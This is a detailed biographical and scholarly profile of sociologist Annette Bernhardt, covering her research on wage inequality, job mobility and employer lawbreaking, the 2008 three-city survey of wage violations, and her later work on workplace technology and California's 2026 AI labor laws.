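# Annette Bernhardt: from research on low-wage work to workplace technology at the UC Berkeley Labor Center

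## Training, posts and the terms of the field

Annette Bernhardt is an American sociologist who has studied low-wage work in the United States since the early 1990s, first at universities and advocacy organizations and since 2013 at the University of California, Berkeley. Bernhardt built up the Technology and Work Program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, a research and education unit that works with unions and policymakers. The program studies what happens to workers when employers adopt artificial intelligence and other digital tools.

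Around the end of September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a group of laws on AI at work, one of which bars managers from using AI to discipline or fire people without human oversight. When the journalist Brian Merchant asked Bernhardt for comment, she called the signing a breakthrough and said "there are literally no rules of the road" for employers who use software to track and manage staff (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

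Most of Bernhardt's publications concern hotel cleaners, shop assistants, restaurant kitchens and underpaid overtime. The title of a talk Bernhardt gave at a Georgetown University conference in April 2021, "Workers' Technology Rights as 21st Century Labor Standards," links that research to technology. On this view, software that sets shifts or recommends dismissals raises an old question about what an employer may do to people with little bargaining power, and who checks. Khan and Bernhardt (2025) observed in *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* that policymakers had typically concentrated on consumer privacy and the existential risks of the most advanced models, and had rarely made workers a central concern.

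### Four terms

Low-wage work means jobs near the bottom of the pay scale, such as fast-food cashier. Researchers choose their own cutoffs, so two counts of low-wage workers are comparable only if their cutoffs match.

Job quality covers a job's pay, benefits, hours, security, safety and chances to advance. Employment statistics count one job for each of two supermarket cashiers earning $17 an hour, even if one has health insurance and sees the schedule two weeks ahead while the other has no insurance and learns each evening whether there is a shift the next day.

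Labor standards are the legal minimums for work and the customary norms that employers and workers have built on them. For example, US federal law requires employers to pay most hourly workers overtime at one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond 40 in a week. A dishwasher on $16 an hour who works 45 hours should therefore get 40 × $16 plus 5 × $24, or $760. An employer who pays the flat rate for all 45 hours pays $720, which is $40 too little.

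Enforcement is what governments and others do to make employers obey the law. In the dishwasher's case, a state inspector might compare the time cards with the pay slips and order the restaurant to pay the missing $40. Unions can do some of this work, and so can worker centers, which are community organizations that help workers who mostly have no union.

### Sociology at Chicago and the measurement of inequality

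Bernhardt earned three degrees in sociology: a BA from Barnard College, part of Columbia University, in 1986, and an MA (1988) and a PhD (1993) from the University of Chicago. Bernhardt's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a year as an exchange scholar at Harvard in 1989 and a research post in 1990 and 1991 at the National Opinion Research Center, a survey organization in Chicago.

In 1993 Bernhardt published a book chapter on parents' involvement in schools. The first journal articles followed, written with the sociologist Martina Morris and the statistician Mark Handcock. They were statistical and dealt with a dispute over why American earnings had grown more unequal. One camp argued that the economy was creating many high-skill, high-wage jobs and leaving less-skilled workers behind, which economists and sociologists called the job-skill mismatch. The other saw polarization, with the shift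 to services adding jobs at the top and bottom while the middle shrank. Both camps cited the same summary statistics.

An invented example shows why that could not settle anything. Five workers all earn $20 an hour. In one version of the next ten years, four stay at $20 and the fifth moves into a skilled job at $45. In another, three stay at $20, one drops to $10 and one climbs to $30. In the second version, the average wage and the median, the wage of the person in the middle of the ranking, are both still $20, so those two figures show no change. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. It rises from 0 to 0.16 in both versions, so it cannot show whether the top has pulled away or the middle has shrunk.

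In "Economic Inequality: New Methods for New Trends" (*American Sociological Review*, 1994), Morris, Bernhardt and Handcock proposed comparing whole distributions instead. Alderson, Beckfield and Nielsen describe how they applied the method to household incomes in *Exactly How has Income Inequality Changed?* (2005). The researcher ranks everyone in a starting year by income, divides the ranking into ten equal groups, or deciles, and notes the dollar amounts at the cuts. The researcher then rescales the later year's incomes so that the two medians match, which removes general growth from the comparison, and counts how many people in the later year fall between each pair of cuts. If the shape of the distribution has stayed the same, every band still holds 10 percent. If a band now holds 15 percent, the ratio of new share to old is 1.5. The full set of these ratios is the relative distribution.

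The 1994 paper also condensed the ratios into one number, the median relative polarization index. With Q groups, and g(i) for the ratio in group i, the formula is:

MRP = 4/(Q − 2) × Σ |(i − ½)/Q − ½| × g(i) − Q/(Q − 2)

The sum runs over all the groups. The expression between the bars is a group's distance from the median, so growth in the tails counts for more than growth near the center. The index is 0 when nothing has changed, rises toward 1 as people move to the extremes and falls toward −1 as they converge on the middle. If the top and bottom deciles each grow to 15 percent, the two middle deciles each shrink to 5 percent and the rest stay at 10 percent, the index is 0.20. Researchers can also compute the index separately for the lower and upper halves to see which tail contributed more.

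The three authors applied the method to yearly earnings from 1967 to 1987 in the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. The results supported the polarization thesis more than the mismatch account, but they varied a good deal by race, gender and period, and the authors concluded that the polarization thesis also needed refining.

Later work by Alderson and colleagues found a similar pattern in household income across 16 rich countries, where rising inequality generally went with growth at both ends of the distribution. The upper tail contributed more in the United States between 1974 and 2000, and the lower tail contributed more in Britain between 1969 and 1999. Household income depends on who lives together as well as on wages, so the two sets of data are not fully comparable. A relative distribution shows where people have moved on the scale, but other evidence is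 needed to explain why.

In 1995 the same three authors examined the pay gap between women and men in "Women's Gains or Men's Losses?", a paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Morris recounts in *Vive la Différence* that for close to half a century, the usual estimate was that women earned sixty cents for each dollar men earned. When the gap began to narrow in the 1980s, many people took it as a sign that equality was near, and a common explanation was that women had gained in education and experience. The gap can also narrow because men's wages fall. If the median man's wage drops from $20 to $18 while the median woman's stays at $12, the ratio of her wage to his rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

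The real data were more complicated, because white men's earnings were spreading toward both the high and low ends of the distribution. The authors developed a way to separate the effects of changes in men's earnings from those of changes in women's. They found that this polarization had played a critical part in women's relative gains, more so for white women than for Black women, and predicted that women's relative progress would slow.

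The approach shows more about the earnings gap between women and men than any single ratio can. In *Relative Distribution*, Handcock and Morris (2003) placed women who worked full-time all year in 1997 into the men's earnings ranking. About 20 percent of the women were in the men's bottom decile, about 75 percent earned less than the median man, and fewer than 5 percent reached the men's top decile. Most of the difference disappeared once Handcock and Morris matched the medians, so women's earnings were distributed largely as men's were, but at a lower level.

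Morris and Handcock published a book on the method in 1999, and Handcock (2023) maintains a software package for it. Bernhardt kept working with them on wage data for some years and wrote a book with them. But Bernhardt's jobs after Chicago led toward research on the employers who set the wages.

### From Teachers College to Berkeley

From 1994 to 1999 Bernhardt was a senior research associate at the Institute on Education and the Economy, a research group on schooling and work at Teachers College, Columbia University's school of education. Much of her work there consisted of case studies of service industries. One of them, written with Douglas Slater and published in 1998, was a study of banking titled "What Technology Can and Cannot Do," so her interest in technology at work goes back well before the present debate about AI.

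Bernhardt then worked at the Center on Wisconsin Strategy, a policy center at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, from 2000 to 2002. Its researchers looked for ways for firms to compete through skill and decent pay, an approach they called the high road. Bernhardt's work there included *Can't Afford to Lose a Bad Job*, a 2001 report on Latino workers in Dane County, the county around Madison. The center published it jointly with a local interfaith coalition for workers. Such partnerships became a regular part of Bernhardt's work. According to the California Policy Lab's profile of Bernhardt, this included a leading role in developing research with immigrant worker centers and unions.

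In 2002 Bernhardt moved to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University's law school, and was deputy director of its poverty program until 2007. Her early work there included a study of New York City's living wage law, which the center issued in 2002 with the Fiscal Policy Institute, a research group on state and city budgets. Living wage laws typically require companies that do business with a city to pay more than the ordinary minimum wage. The study covered how the law would operate and its effects on the city, businesses and working families.

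The National Employment Law Project, where Bernhardt was policy co-director from 2008 to 2013, is a national advocacy organization for low-wage and unemployed workers. California Policy Lab describes the job as coordinating policy analysis and research support for campaigns on living wages, enforcement and economic development. The organization's reports from these years were meant for use in political disputes, and it published them itself, without review by a journal's referees. Some of the research later went through academic review, including papers from the 2008 survey of employers' violations of workplace law, on which Bernhardt was a principal investigator.

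*The Low-Wage Recovery and Growing Inequality*, from 2012, is a good example of Bernhardt's policy work. It was the latest in a series of reports, begun in 2010, on the jobs the American economy lost in the 2007 to 2009 recession and those it added afterwards. The headline number in a recovery is total employment, but Bernhardt's reports looked at what the new jobs paid. If a recession destroys 100 jobs at $20 an hour and the recovery creates 100 at $11 (invented figures again), employment fully recovers but the hourly wage bill is 45 percent lower. As the 2012 title indicates, the report concluded that growth had tilted toward low-wage jobs. The reports applied the 1994 argument to policy, since a total, like an average, can stay level while the distribution underneath it changes.

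In *The Good Jobs Deficit* (2011), Bernhardt used occupational data, which show what an occupation usually pays, but a particular new job may pay more or less. Data from early in a recovery also may not represent the whole recovery, if low-wage employers resume hiring sooner than others.

Bernhardt came to Berkeley in 2013 as a senior researcher at the Institute for Research on Labor and Employment, the Labor Center's parent body, and was also a visiting professor of sociology until 2015. American cities had begun to set their own minimum wages. Between 2014 and 2016, Bernhardt worked on studies for places considering this: first San Francisco, Oakland and San Diego, then Los Angeles, Sacramento and Contra Costa County, and finally San Jose and Santa Clara County, where the proposal was $15 an hour by 2019.

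These prospective studies estimated a law's effects before it existed. A city council can use such estimates to see roughly how many people would get a raise. The estimates are weaker on employers, who may raise prices, cut hours or find that better-paid staff quit less often, and only data from after the increase can show which of these happened. A 2015 report by the Berkeley and UCLA labor centers, also on Bernhardt's list of publications, examined how cities and the state could work together to enforce the new minimum wages.

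Bernhardt directed the Labor Center's Low-Wage Work Program from 2017 to 2020 and became director of the Technology and Work Program in 2021. *Data and Algorithms in the Workplace* (Bottomley 2020) had already appeared under the second program's name in November 2020, shortly before Bernhardt became its director.

### The change of role in 2026

Bernhardt no longer directs the program. The byline of Khan and Bernhardt, dated 3 November 2025, still lists Bernhardt as director. The Center opened applications for the post on 6 March 2026. The advertisement, UC Berkeley Labor Center's *Technology and Work Program Director (Full Specialist)* (2026), gave an expected start that spring and a first term of one year, with a possible extension. By 1 October 2026, Merchant was describing Bernhardt as the Center's Senior Tech Policy Advisor.

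Several online biographies are out of date. Brookings' *Annette Bernhardt* and Data & Society's *Annette Bernhardt* both list the directorship as current, although the Brookings page records that Bernhardt's fellowship there, which began in 2024, has ended.

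## Three books on job quality and mobility, 2001 to 2008

The polarization research of the early 1990s compared all earners in one year with all earners in another, so it could not show whether the same people stayed at the bottom. Bernhardt's next large project followed individual workers through their early careers to find out how many moved up. She then co-edited two books about employers. The first examined why some firms create worse jobs than others in the same industry, and the second examined what happens when firms evade or break the rules.

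### Two groups of young men

In *Divergent Paths* (2001), Bernhardt, Morris and colleagues studied economic mobility, meaning how far workers' wages rise over their working lives. The book won prizes from Princeton and Cornell. It compares two groups from the National Longitudinal Surveys, a US government program that interviews the same people repeatedly for years. Interviewers followed one group from 1966 to 1981 and the other from 1979 to 1994. Both groups were 14 to 22 years old at the start and 30 to 38 at the end. The 1966 group started work at the end of a long economic boom, and the 1979 group during a period of recession, deregulation and weakening unions.

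In a review titled *Divergent Paths*, Boal (2002) explained why repeated interviews matter. People can cushion a temporary drop in pay by borrowing or saving, but not a permanent one, and the data used in most research on wage inequality made it impossible to tell the two apart.

The book covers nearly 5,200 white men. More than half of the minority men in the 1966 survey had dropped out, and interviewers had not consistently asked women the same questions as men. Bernhardt argued in a news release, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study* (2002), that losses among white men were telling because they had traditionally been the most protected workers. Still, the results do not apply to everyone else. Morris said in University of Washington Magazine's *Success is getting more elusive as inequality grows, professor contends in book* that women and minorities had made some gains in these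 years, although inequality also grew within those groups.

In a chapter of Neumark's *On the Job* (2000), the authors describe how they counted job changes. The surveys gave each employer a code, and the authors compared the code for a man's main job in one year with the code two years later, for six pairs of years. They counted a man as having changed jobs if he had a new employer or was no longer working. They did not distinguish men who quit for a better job from men whose plant closed, because the earlier survey too often lacked the reason for leaving.

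For wages, the authors wanted each man's long-run path without the noise of a single good or bad year. They split the logarithm of the hourly wage into three parts:

log wage = average path + personal path + temporary change

The average path depends on age, education and work experience. The personal path is how far one man's career runs above or below that average, and it has its own starting level, slope and curve. The two paths add up to the permanent wage. A man who earns $12 for years, gets $18 on a one-off contract and then goes back to $12 has a nearly flat permanent wage.

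The main results below come from the chapter in Neumark's volume, University of Wisconsin–Madison and University of Washington Magazine.

| | 1966 group | 1979 group |
|---|---|---|
| Left their employer within two years | 46.4% | 52.7% |
| Typical rise in hourly wage from age 16 to 36 (1992 dollars) | $8.65 | $6.69 |
| No rise in permanent wage, or a fall | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| In a low-wage career over the long run | 12.2% | 27.6% |
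| Median hourly wage in the final year, high school graduates (1999 dollars) | $16.36 | $12.93 |
| Median hourly wage in the final year, bachelor's degree or more (1999 dollars) | $20.01 | $18.42 |

The share in low-wage careers depends on the authors' cutoff, but the other figures show the same trend. The gap between high and low achievers widened by about 20 percent, mainly because men at the bottom did much worse. Over the 16 years, high school graduates in the 1979 group earned $116,000 less in total than those in the 1966 group, and college graduates earned $40,000 less.

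The finding for college graduates is less certain. In a 1999 report listed in the National Longitudinal Surveys bibliography, Scott and Bernhardt found that wage growth had increased for men with a bachelor's degree or more. By 2002 Bernhardt was reporting lower gains for most college graduates, and only those in finance, insurance and real estate were consistently ahead. In both accounts, high school graduates lost ground.

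Part of the explanation lay in how young men fared when they changed jobs. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Divergent Paths* grant summary contrasts the "job shopping" of the 1970s, when each move tended to bring better pay, with the "job churning" of the 1980s, when many young workers moved between short-term jobs without advancing. In the 1966 group, men with some college who changed employers gained about 1.1 times as much as job changers without college. In the 1979 group they gained about 3.3 times as much, because the gains had held up for men with college experience but shrunk for the others. The authors described this pattern without claiming that it was causal, since men who change jobs may differ from those who stay.

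### Had jobs become less stable?

Other researchers were not sure that job changing had increased. Neumark (2000), in *Changes in Job Stability and Job Security*, recalled a 1996 symposium at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Some economists there, including Neumark, reported almost no change in job stability over the 1970s and 1980s, while others reported large declines. Neumark suggested, half joking, that the Russell Sage Foundation lock everyone in a room until they agreed. The foundation instead paid for a conference, where Bernhardt and her co-authors presented their results.

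Much of the disagreement came from the surveys. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which also follows people over time, had no employer codes, so researchers had to infer job changes from answers about length of service. The wording of those questions had changed over the years, as had the question in the Current Population Survey. The National Longitudinal Surveys had consistent employer codes, but the 1966 survey had permanently lost 25.8 percent of its sample, compared with 7.8 percent for the 1979 survey, partly because the 1966 survey dropped anyone who missed two interviews in a row. If the men it lost were the ones who changed jobs most often, the 1966 group would look more stable than it was.

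After Bernhardt and her co-authors adjusted for differences between the groups in age, education, experience, time in the job and local unemployment, the odds of leaving an employer within two years were 43 percent higher for the 1979 group. Odds are the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying, so an increase of that size would raise a man's chance of leaving from 46 percent to about 55 percent. Lower marriage rates, longer schooling and the shift of jobs into retail and other services accounted for some of the increase. After adjusting for these factors as well, the odds were still 19 percent higher. The increase was larger in manufacturing and other traditionally unionized industries, where jobs had once been steadier.

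They then tested whether the missing men could have produced the result. The separation rates in their data closely matched those in the Panel Study. Over two years from 1978, the rate was 36.7 percent in their data and 36.5 percent in the Panel Study; over two years from 1989, the rates were 40.8 and 41.8 percent. Their rates differed from the Current Population Survey's by up to six percentage points, however, and they accepted that reconciling the two would take much more work. They also added back the observations that the lost men would have contributed. Even under the assumptions least favorable to their result, the 43 percent increase in the odds fell only to 35 percent.

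Neumark found the case "relatively compelling" and thought that timing explained most of the remaining conflict. The two groups mainly contrast the 1970s with the 1980s, and David Jaeger and Ann Huff Stevens had found that the share of workers with less than 18 months in their job rose until about 1983 and then stopped rising. In *Has Job Stability Declined Yet?*, Neumark, Polsky and Hansen found a modest decline in stability in the early 1990s and a sharper one among workers with more than a few years in the job, but no proof of a long-term trend. The increase that *Divergent Paths* reports is therefore well supported for young white men across the 1970s and 1980s, but it does not show that long-term employment was disappearing.

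The claim about pay was more open to challenge. Using another survey, Peter Gottschalk and Robert Moffitt found no decline in the wage gains from changing jobs. Neumark thought there was too little evidence to decide. Later research has tended to support Bernhardt. Maume and Wilson (2015), in *Determinants of Declining Wage Mobility in the New Economy*, compared the 1979 group with young men first interviewed in 1997 and found that fewer of the later group had rapid wage growth. Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026), in *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, concluded that a weaker job ladder, the process by which workers move to better-paying employers, had contributed to four decades of wage stagnation.

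Two economics and business scholars at Morris's university raised other objections in University of Washington Magazine. Ed Rice thought price indexes were too unreliable to compare living standards over 20 years. An error in the index could change the typical man's measured loss, but it could not create the wider gap between winners and losers, because it would affect everyone in a group alike. Rice also objected that the wage figures left out fringe benefits, especially health insurance, whose value had risen. This objection is stronger, because total pay may have grown when wages did not.

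Ending the study in 1994 also made the 1979 group's prospects look somewhat worse than they turned out to be. Interviews in 1996 and 1998 found the group's wages rising at every level of education. The authors replied that these men could no longer match the lifetime income of their predecessors.

Shelly Lundberg accepted the numbers but disputed the explanation. Morris and her colleagues blamed companies that had contracted out work and removed layers of management, leaving employees fewer chances for promotion. Lundberg called this conjecture: "We can't see the operations of career ladders in the data." A survey of workers could not settle the question, so someone had to study the employers.

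### The high road and the low road

*Low-Wage America* (2003), which Bernhardt edited with Eileen Appelbaum and Richard Murnane, uses industry case studies. Researchers using this method typically visit workplaces, interview managers and staff, and compare firms that sell similar products or services.

The comparison is between two business strategies. A firm on the low road competes on price, keeps labor costs low and accepts high turnover as a result. A firm on the high road, the approach that Bernhardt's colleagues in Wisconsin favored, competes on quality and expects to earn back what it spends on pay, training and promotion through better service and staff who stay. If both kinds of firm survive in the same market, bad jobs are at least partly the result of employers' choices.

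Bernhardt wrote the hotel chapter, "The Coffee Pot Wars: Unions and Firm Restructuring in the Hotel Industry," with Laura Dresser and Erin Hatton. Hotels suit the question because their rooms must be cleaned on site, so foreign competition cannot explain why cleaners at one hotel earn less than cleaners at another across the street.

An invented example shows how a union can affect a hotel cleaner's workload. The cleaner does 15 rooms a day at 30 minutes each. The hotel then puts a coffee maker in every room to attract business travelers. Washing and refilling each one takes two minutes, which adds half an hour to the day's work. The manager can reduce the quota to 14 rooms, pay for the extra time, or change nothing and let the cleaner skip a break. If a union contract sets the quota, the manager has to negotiate. A union that covers most of a city's hotels also makes it less risky for a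 hotel to treat its cleaners well, because its local rivals no longer have much lower labor costs.

Case studies show well how companies make decisions and who is worse off as a result. One profitable high-road hotel is also enough to disprove the claim that competition leaves hotels no alternative to the low road. But a handful of hotels cannot show how common the high road is, and managers who let researchers in may run better workplaces than those who refuse. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. If unionized hotels pay more, the union may be responsible, or unions may have organized the large, expensive hotels that could already afford higher wages.

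Researchers can reduce these problems by adding other kinds of evidence. Julia Lane and three colleagues combined case studies with quantitative data in the book's chapter on food service. In 2010, Bernhardt, Dresser and two European researchers published a comparison of hotel cleaners in the United States and in European countries with different labor institutions.

### Below the low road

A low-road hotel can still obey the law, but *The Gloves-Off Economy* (2008), edited by Bernhardt, Boushey, Dresser and Chris Tilly, is about employers who evade or break labor standards, whether laws or norms. The editors argued that these employers put pressure on the rest, because a contractor that pays overtime may lose the job to one that does not. Their opening chapter, *An Introduction to the “Gloves-off” Economy* (2008), sorts the practices into four groups.

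| | Getting around the rule | Discarding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | **Evasion:** a store hires an outside firm to clean its floors and denies responsibility when that firm pays less than the minimum wage | **Violation:** a restaurant pays its own dishwasher less than the minimum wage |
| Norms | **Erosion:** a Burger King franchise in Massachusetts offered health insurance but halved its contribution, and only 3 of 27 employees signed up | **Abandonment:** a supermarket turns full-time jobs into part-time ones for good |

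The distinction between evasion and violation matters for policy because an inspector can order the restaurant to pay what it owes, but the store may owe the cleaner nothing unless the law treats it as an employer too. The editors admitted that the two can overlap, since a company may choose a contractor because it expects the contractor to break the law. They also accepted that many firms use subcontractors for other reasons and do not harm workers.

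Researchers first used the term "informal sector" for developing countries, and it mostly means tiny businesses and self-employment. The editors were interested in people who work for established employers, including the very largest, such as Walmart, which was facing a series of overtime lawsuits at the time. The secondary labor market, which Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore described in 1971, is closer to the editors' subject. It consists of jobs that fall short of common standards, and later economists extended the term to bad jobs in general. But a bad job can be entirely legal, and the theory did not deal with employers who break the law.

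### Why employers take the gloves off

The editors set out four rival explanations for unregulated work. Dualists see it as left over from older ways of producing things. Survivalists hold that families improvise because the economy creates too few jobs. Legalists blame excessive regulation, a view associated with the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. Structuralists blame employers' efforts to hold down labor costs.

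Bernhardt and colleagues granted that all four explanations had some merit but favored a structuralist account that begins in the 1970s, mainly for historical reasons. From the 1930s until the 1970s, large companies promoted from within, unions grew and Congress added protections. Companies then began to break themselves up and outsource work. In 1996, as AT&T prepared to lay off an estimated 40,000 people, one of its vice presidents advised workers to think of themselves as self-employed vendors. Union membership fell from almost one in three workers in 1948 to one in eight by 2005. Changes in welfare and immigration policy also left more people unable to refuse a bad job or complain about it.

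Enforcement also weakened. Between 1975 and 2004, the number of federal workplace investigators fell by 14 percent while the number of workers they were supposed to protect grew by 55 percent, so the number of investigators per worker fell by more than 40 percent.

The same chapter also contains evidence that a legalist could use in reply. The Labor Department administered 18 workplace regulations in 1940 and 189 in 1994. When Massachusetts introduced health insurance requirements for firms with 11 or more employees, one owner split his company into smaller firms to get below the threshold.

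The reply is less convincing for the minimum wage. Congress created the federal minimum in 1938, and inflation had greatly reduced its value since the late 1960s. As the minimum became less of a burden on employers, they should have evaded it less, unless something else had changed.

The two explanations can also work together. Suppose a restaurant saves $10,000 a year by not paying overtime, and has a 2 percent chance of an inspection that would make it pay back twice that amount. The expected penalty is $400, so breaking the law is profitable. The legalist remedy is to relax the overtime rule, which would reduce the savings from breaking it. Bernhardt and her co-editors wanted to make inspections more likely. The example doesn't show which would do more good, but only the legalist remedy takes away something the workers were entitled to.

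### Were the practices spreading?

The book mainly argued that gloves-off practices had spread from sweatshops into much of the economy. The evidence is strongest for norms. Bernhardt and colleagues reported that the share of workers with employer health insurance fell from 69 percent in 1979 to 56 percent in 2004, and the share of full-time employees with any retirement plan from 91 percent in 1985 to 65 percent in 2003. These figures are also relevant to Rice's objection to *Divergent Paths*. Counting benefits raises the pay of workers who kept their insurance, but it also widens the gap between them and workers who lost theirs.

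The best evidence on lawbreaking came from Labor Department surveys of employers' compliance with minimum wage and overtime law in the late 1990s. In 1999 only 35 percent of apparel plants in New York City complied. The figures were 42 percent for restaurants in Chicago, 43 percent for grocery stores in Los Angeles and 43 percent for residential care homes nationally. These results are very poor, but they count employers, so a plant that underpaid one machinist counts the same as a plant that underpaid everyone. The surveys covered only a few industries and places, and the department had stopped most of them by 2008. A low figure for 1999 also doesn't show whether compliance had been better before.

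The editors acknowledged that there were few broad estimates of violations and that trends were even harder to establish. Their case for a rise rested partly on inference: subcontracting had grown and unions had shrunk, so violations had probably increased. They also had some direct evidence, including a steep rise in illegal firings of union supporters in the 2000s. In Massachusetts, between 8 and 13 percent of employers misclassified staff as independent contractors in 1995–97, and between 13 and 19 percent did so in 2001–03. Independent contractors are self-employed, and most employment law does not protect them.

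*Confronting the Gloves-Off Economy* (2009), the version for policymakers by Bernhardt, Boushey and colleagues, omits that caution. It reports that the Massachusetts figure rose from 8 percent in 1995 to 19 percent in 2003, which pairs the bottom of the earlier range with the top of the later one. The midpoints, 10.5 and 16 percent, would give an increase of 5.5 percentage points instead of 11.

In 2008 there was therefore much better evidence that employers were abandoning norms than that more of them were breaking the law. Bernhardt and a larger group of researchers tried to fill that gap the same year by surveying low-wage workers in three cities.

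## The 2008 survey of wage violations and its report, Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers

The Labor Department's compliance surveys of the 1990s had covered only a few industries, and no other source could show how many workers were losing pay to lawbreaking employers. An enforcement agency's files contain only the cases that someone reported or an inspector found, so a year's overtime cases could be most of the violations or a small fraction. Household surveys such as the census do not ask about hours and pay in enough detail, and they tend to miss the people most at risk. Many unauthorized immigrants are missing from the official lists that interviewers use to find people, and those who are found may be afraid to talk. Someone paid in cash, for example, may refuse to discuss it for fear of losing the job.

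*Broken Laws, Unprotected Workers* (Bernhardt, Milkman and colleagues, 2009) reported on a survey designed to reach these people. Between January and August 2008, the researchers interviewed 4,387 front-line workers in low-wage industries in Chicago, Los Angeles and New York.

The report has eleven authors. Bernhardt, then at the National Employment Law Project, is listed first, followed by the sociologist Ruth Milkman, the urban planning scholar Nik Theodore and Douglas Heckathorn, the Cornell sociologist who invented the survey's sampling method. The others are Mirabai Auer, James DeFilippis, Ana Luz González, Victor Narro, Jason Perelshteyn, Diana Polson and Michael Spiller. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, one of the survey's four funders, Bernhardt had already worked with collaborators in New York and Chicago to map the industries and jobs affected by unregulated work. The survey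 was meant to measure how common such work was. Bernhardt was also first author of the New York companion report, *Working Without Laws*.

### Whom the survey represents

The researchers defined low-wage work by industry, including those where front-line workers' median hourly wage was below 85 percent of the citywide median. In 2006 dollars, the cutoff was $11.90 in Los Angeles, $12.62 in Chicago and $13.07 in New York. A restaurant cook earning $16 an hour could therefore take part, but a janitor earning $9 could not if the janitor's employer belonged to an industry above the cutoff. Still, the median wage in the sample was $8.02 an hour, and more than three-quarters of the workers earned less than $10.

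The survey excluded managers, professionals, technical workers and independent contractors such as taxi drivers. The remaining population was about 1.64 million people, or 31 percent of front-line workers and 15 percent of all workers in the three cities. The survey's percentages apply only to those 1.64 million workers.

### Recruiting with coupons

Respondent-driven sampling finds participants through workers' acquaintances instead of an official list. In each city the researchers began with a few eligible workers, called seeds, whom they found through their contacts. The seeds did a 60- to 90-minute interview at a church, community college or similar site and received $30, or $50 in New York. They also received a fixed number of numbered coupons to give to other eligible workers they knew. Anyone who brought in a coupon could do the interview, collect the payment and take coupons for the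 next round. The recruiter received another payment for each eligible person who came.

Unlike a stranger at the door, a friend who had already done the interview could vouch that it was confidential. The coupon also served as identification, so nobody had to show papers to enter the building. The limit on coupons kept a few well-connected people from filling the sample with their friends.

Popular people are still more likely to receive a coupon, so the researchers weighted the answers by the size of each person's network. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

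estimated rate = Σ(y ÷ d) / Σ(1 ÷ d)

Here d is the number of eligible workers a respondent knows, and y is 1 if the respondent had a violation and 0 if not. Suppose two respondents know 20 eligible workers each and had no violation, while two others know 5 each and had a violation. The raw rate is 50 percent. The two who know fewer workers each count four times as much because they were a quarter as likely to receive a coupon, so the weighted rate is 80 percent.

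People also tend to recruit others like themselves. The weights can correct for a moderate amount of this, but in 2008 people recruited so heavily within groups defined by race, ethnicity and place of birth that the researchers had to treat each group as a separate sample. They estimated violation rates within the groups, then combined them according to each group's share of the workforce in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. That survey undercounts unauthorized immigrants, so the researchers added an outside estimate of their number, and the final figures depend partly on that estimate.

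### Working out who had been underpaid

The interviewers asked workers for the hours they had worked on each day of the previous week, the money they had received, any deductions and any work before or after the shift. They did not ask whether employers had broken the law, since many workers do not know what the law requires. The researchers used the answers to calculate each worker's hourly wage and compared it with the state minimum, which was $8.00 in California, $7.50 in Illinois and $7.15 in New York.

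A kitchen worker paid a flat $300 a week, for example, would have earned $8.57 an hour in a 35-hour week, which was legal in all three cities. In a 40-hour week, the same pay would have come to $7.50 an hour, which was legal in New York and Chicago but a violation in Los Angeles. The worker might have known only the weekly amount, not the hourly rate.

The researchers also avoided counting the same hours twice. If an employer paid nothing for five hours of overtime, the researchers recorded an overtime violation and left those hours out of the minimum wage calculation.

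### What the survey found

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Earned less than the minimum wage in the previous week | 26% | all workers surveyed |
| Did not get proper overtime pay in the previous week | 76% | those who worked more than 40 hours for one employer |
| Got no pay for work before or after a shift in the previous week | 70% | those who did such work |
| Had at least one pay violation in the previous week | 68% | all workers surveyed |
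| Met with illegal retaliation over their latest complaint or organizing effort | 43% | those who complained or tried to form a union in the past year |
| Filed a workers' compensation claim for their latest serious injury | 8% | those with a serious injury at work in the past three years |

The 76 percent rate for overtime violations applies only to workers who had worked more than 40 hours, about a quarter of the sample. Among all workers, 19 percent had an overtime violation, compared with 26 percent who had a minimum wage violation. Most of those with an overtime violation had received their normal rate for the extra hours without the additional half, and about a fifth had received nothing for those hours.

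The 68 percent depends heavily on a California law that entitles workers to rest breaks. In Los Angeles, 77 percent of the sample had missed a rest break or had one cut short. Los Angeles makes up 45 percent of the population the survey represents, so these workers are about 35 percent of the three-city total, or roughly half of everyone with a pay violation. Many of them had other violations, but the 26 percent is a better guide to serious underpayment.

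The 43 percent retaliation figure covers only workers who had complained or tried to organize, about one in five. Another fifth had faced a serious problem, such as dangerous conditions, but said nothing, and half of them were afraid of losing their job. If the harshest employers had frightened their workers into silence, the figure would understate the risk of complaining to those employers.

Workers' compensation is insurance that employers carry to pay for injuries at work. Few injured workers used it, and half of them reported that their employer responded illegally, such as by firing them or telling them not to file.

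### The loss of $56.4 million a week

Bernhardt and her co-authors also estimated how much money workers were losing. They applied the 68 percent to the full population and calculated that 1,114,074 workers had a pay violation in a given week. Those workers lost an average of $51 each, for a published total of $56.4 million. Multiplying the number of workers by $51 gives $56.8 million because the $51 is rounded. The published annual loss of $2,634 per worker is about $50.65 a week, which gives the published total.

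The $51 is the average loss among workers who had a violation, and it equals 15 percent of average weekly earnings of $339. The average loss across all 1.64 million workers is about $34. The report's executive summary obscures this distinction by stating that "the average worker lost $51." The yearly figure depends on the same losses recurring every week, which data from a single week cannot confirm.

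Minimum wage violations accounted for 58 percent of the lost wages and overtime violations for 22 percent. Rest break violations affected many workers but accounted for only 10 percent.

### Employers mattered more than workers' backgrounds

Thirty percent of women earned less than the minimum wage, compared with 20 percent of men. The rate was 16 percent for workers born in the United States, 31 percent for immigrants, and 47 percent for women who were unauthorized immigrants. It varied at least as much between jobs, from 12 percent for workers who received an hourly wage by company check to 48 percent for those who received cash and whose pay was not set by the hour.

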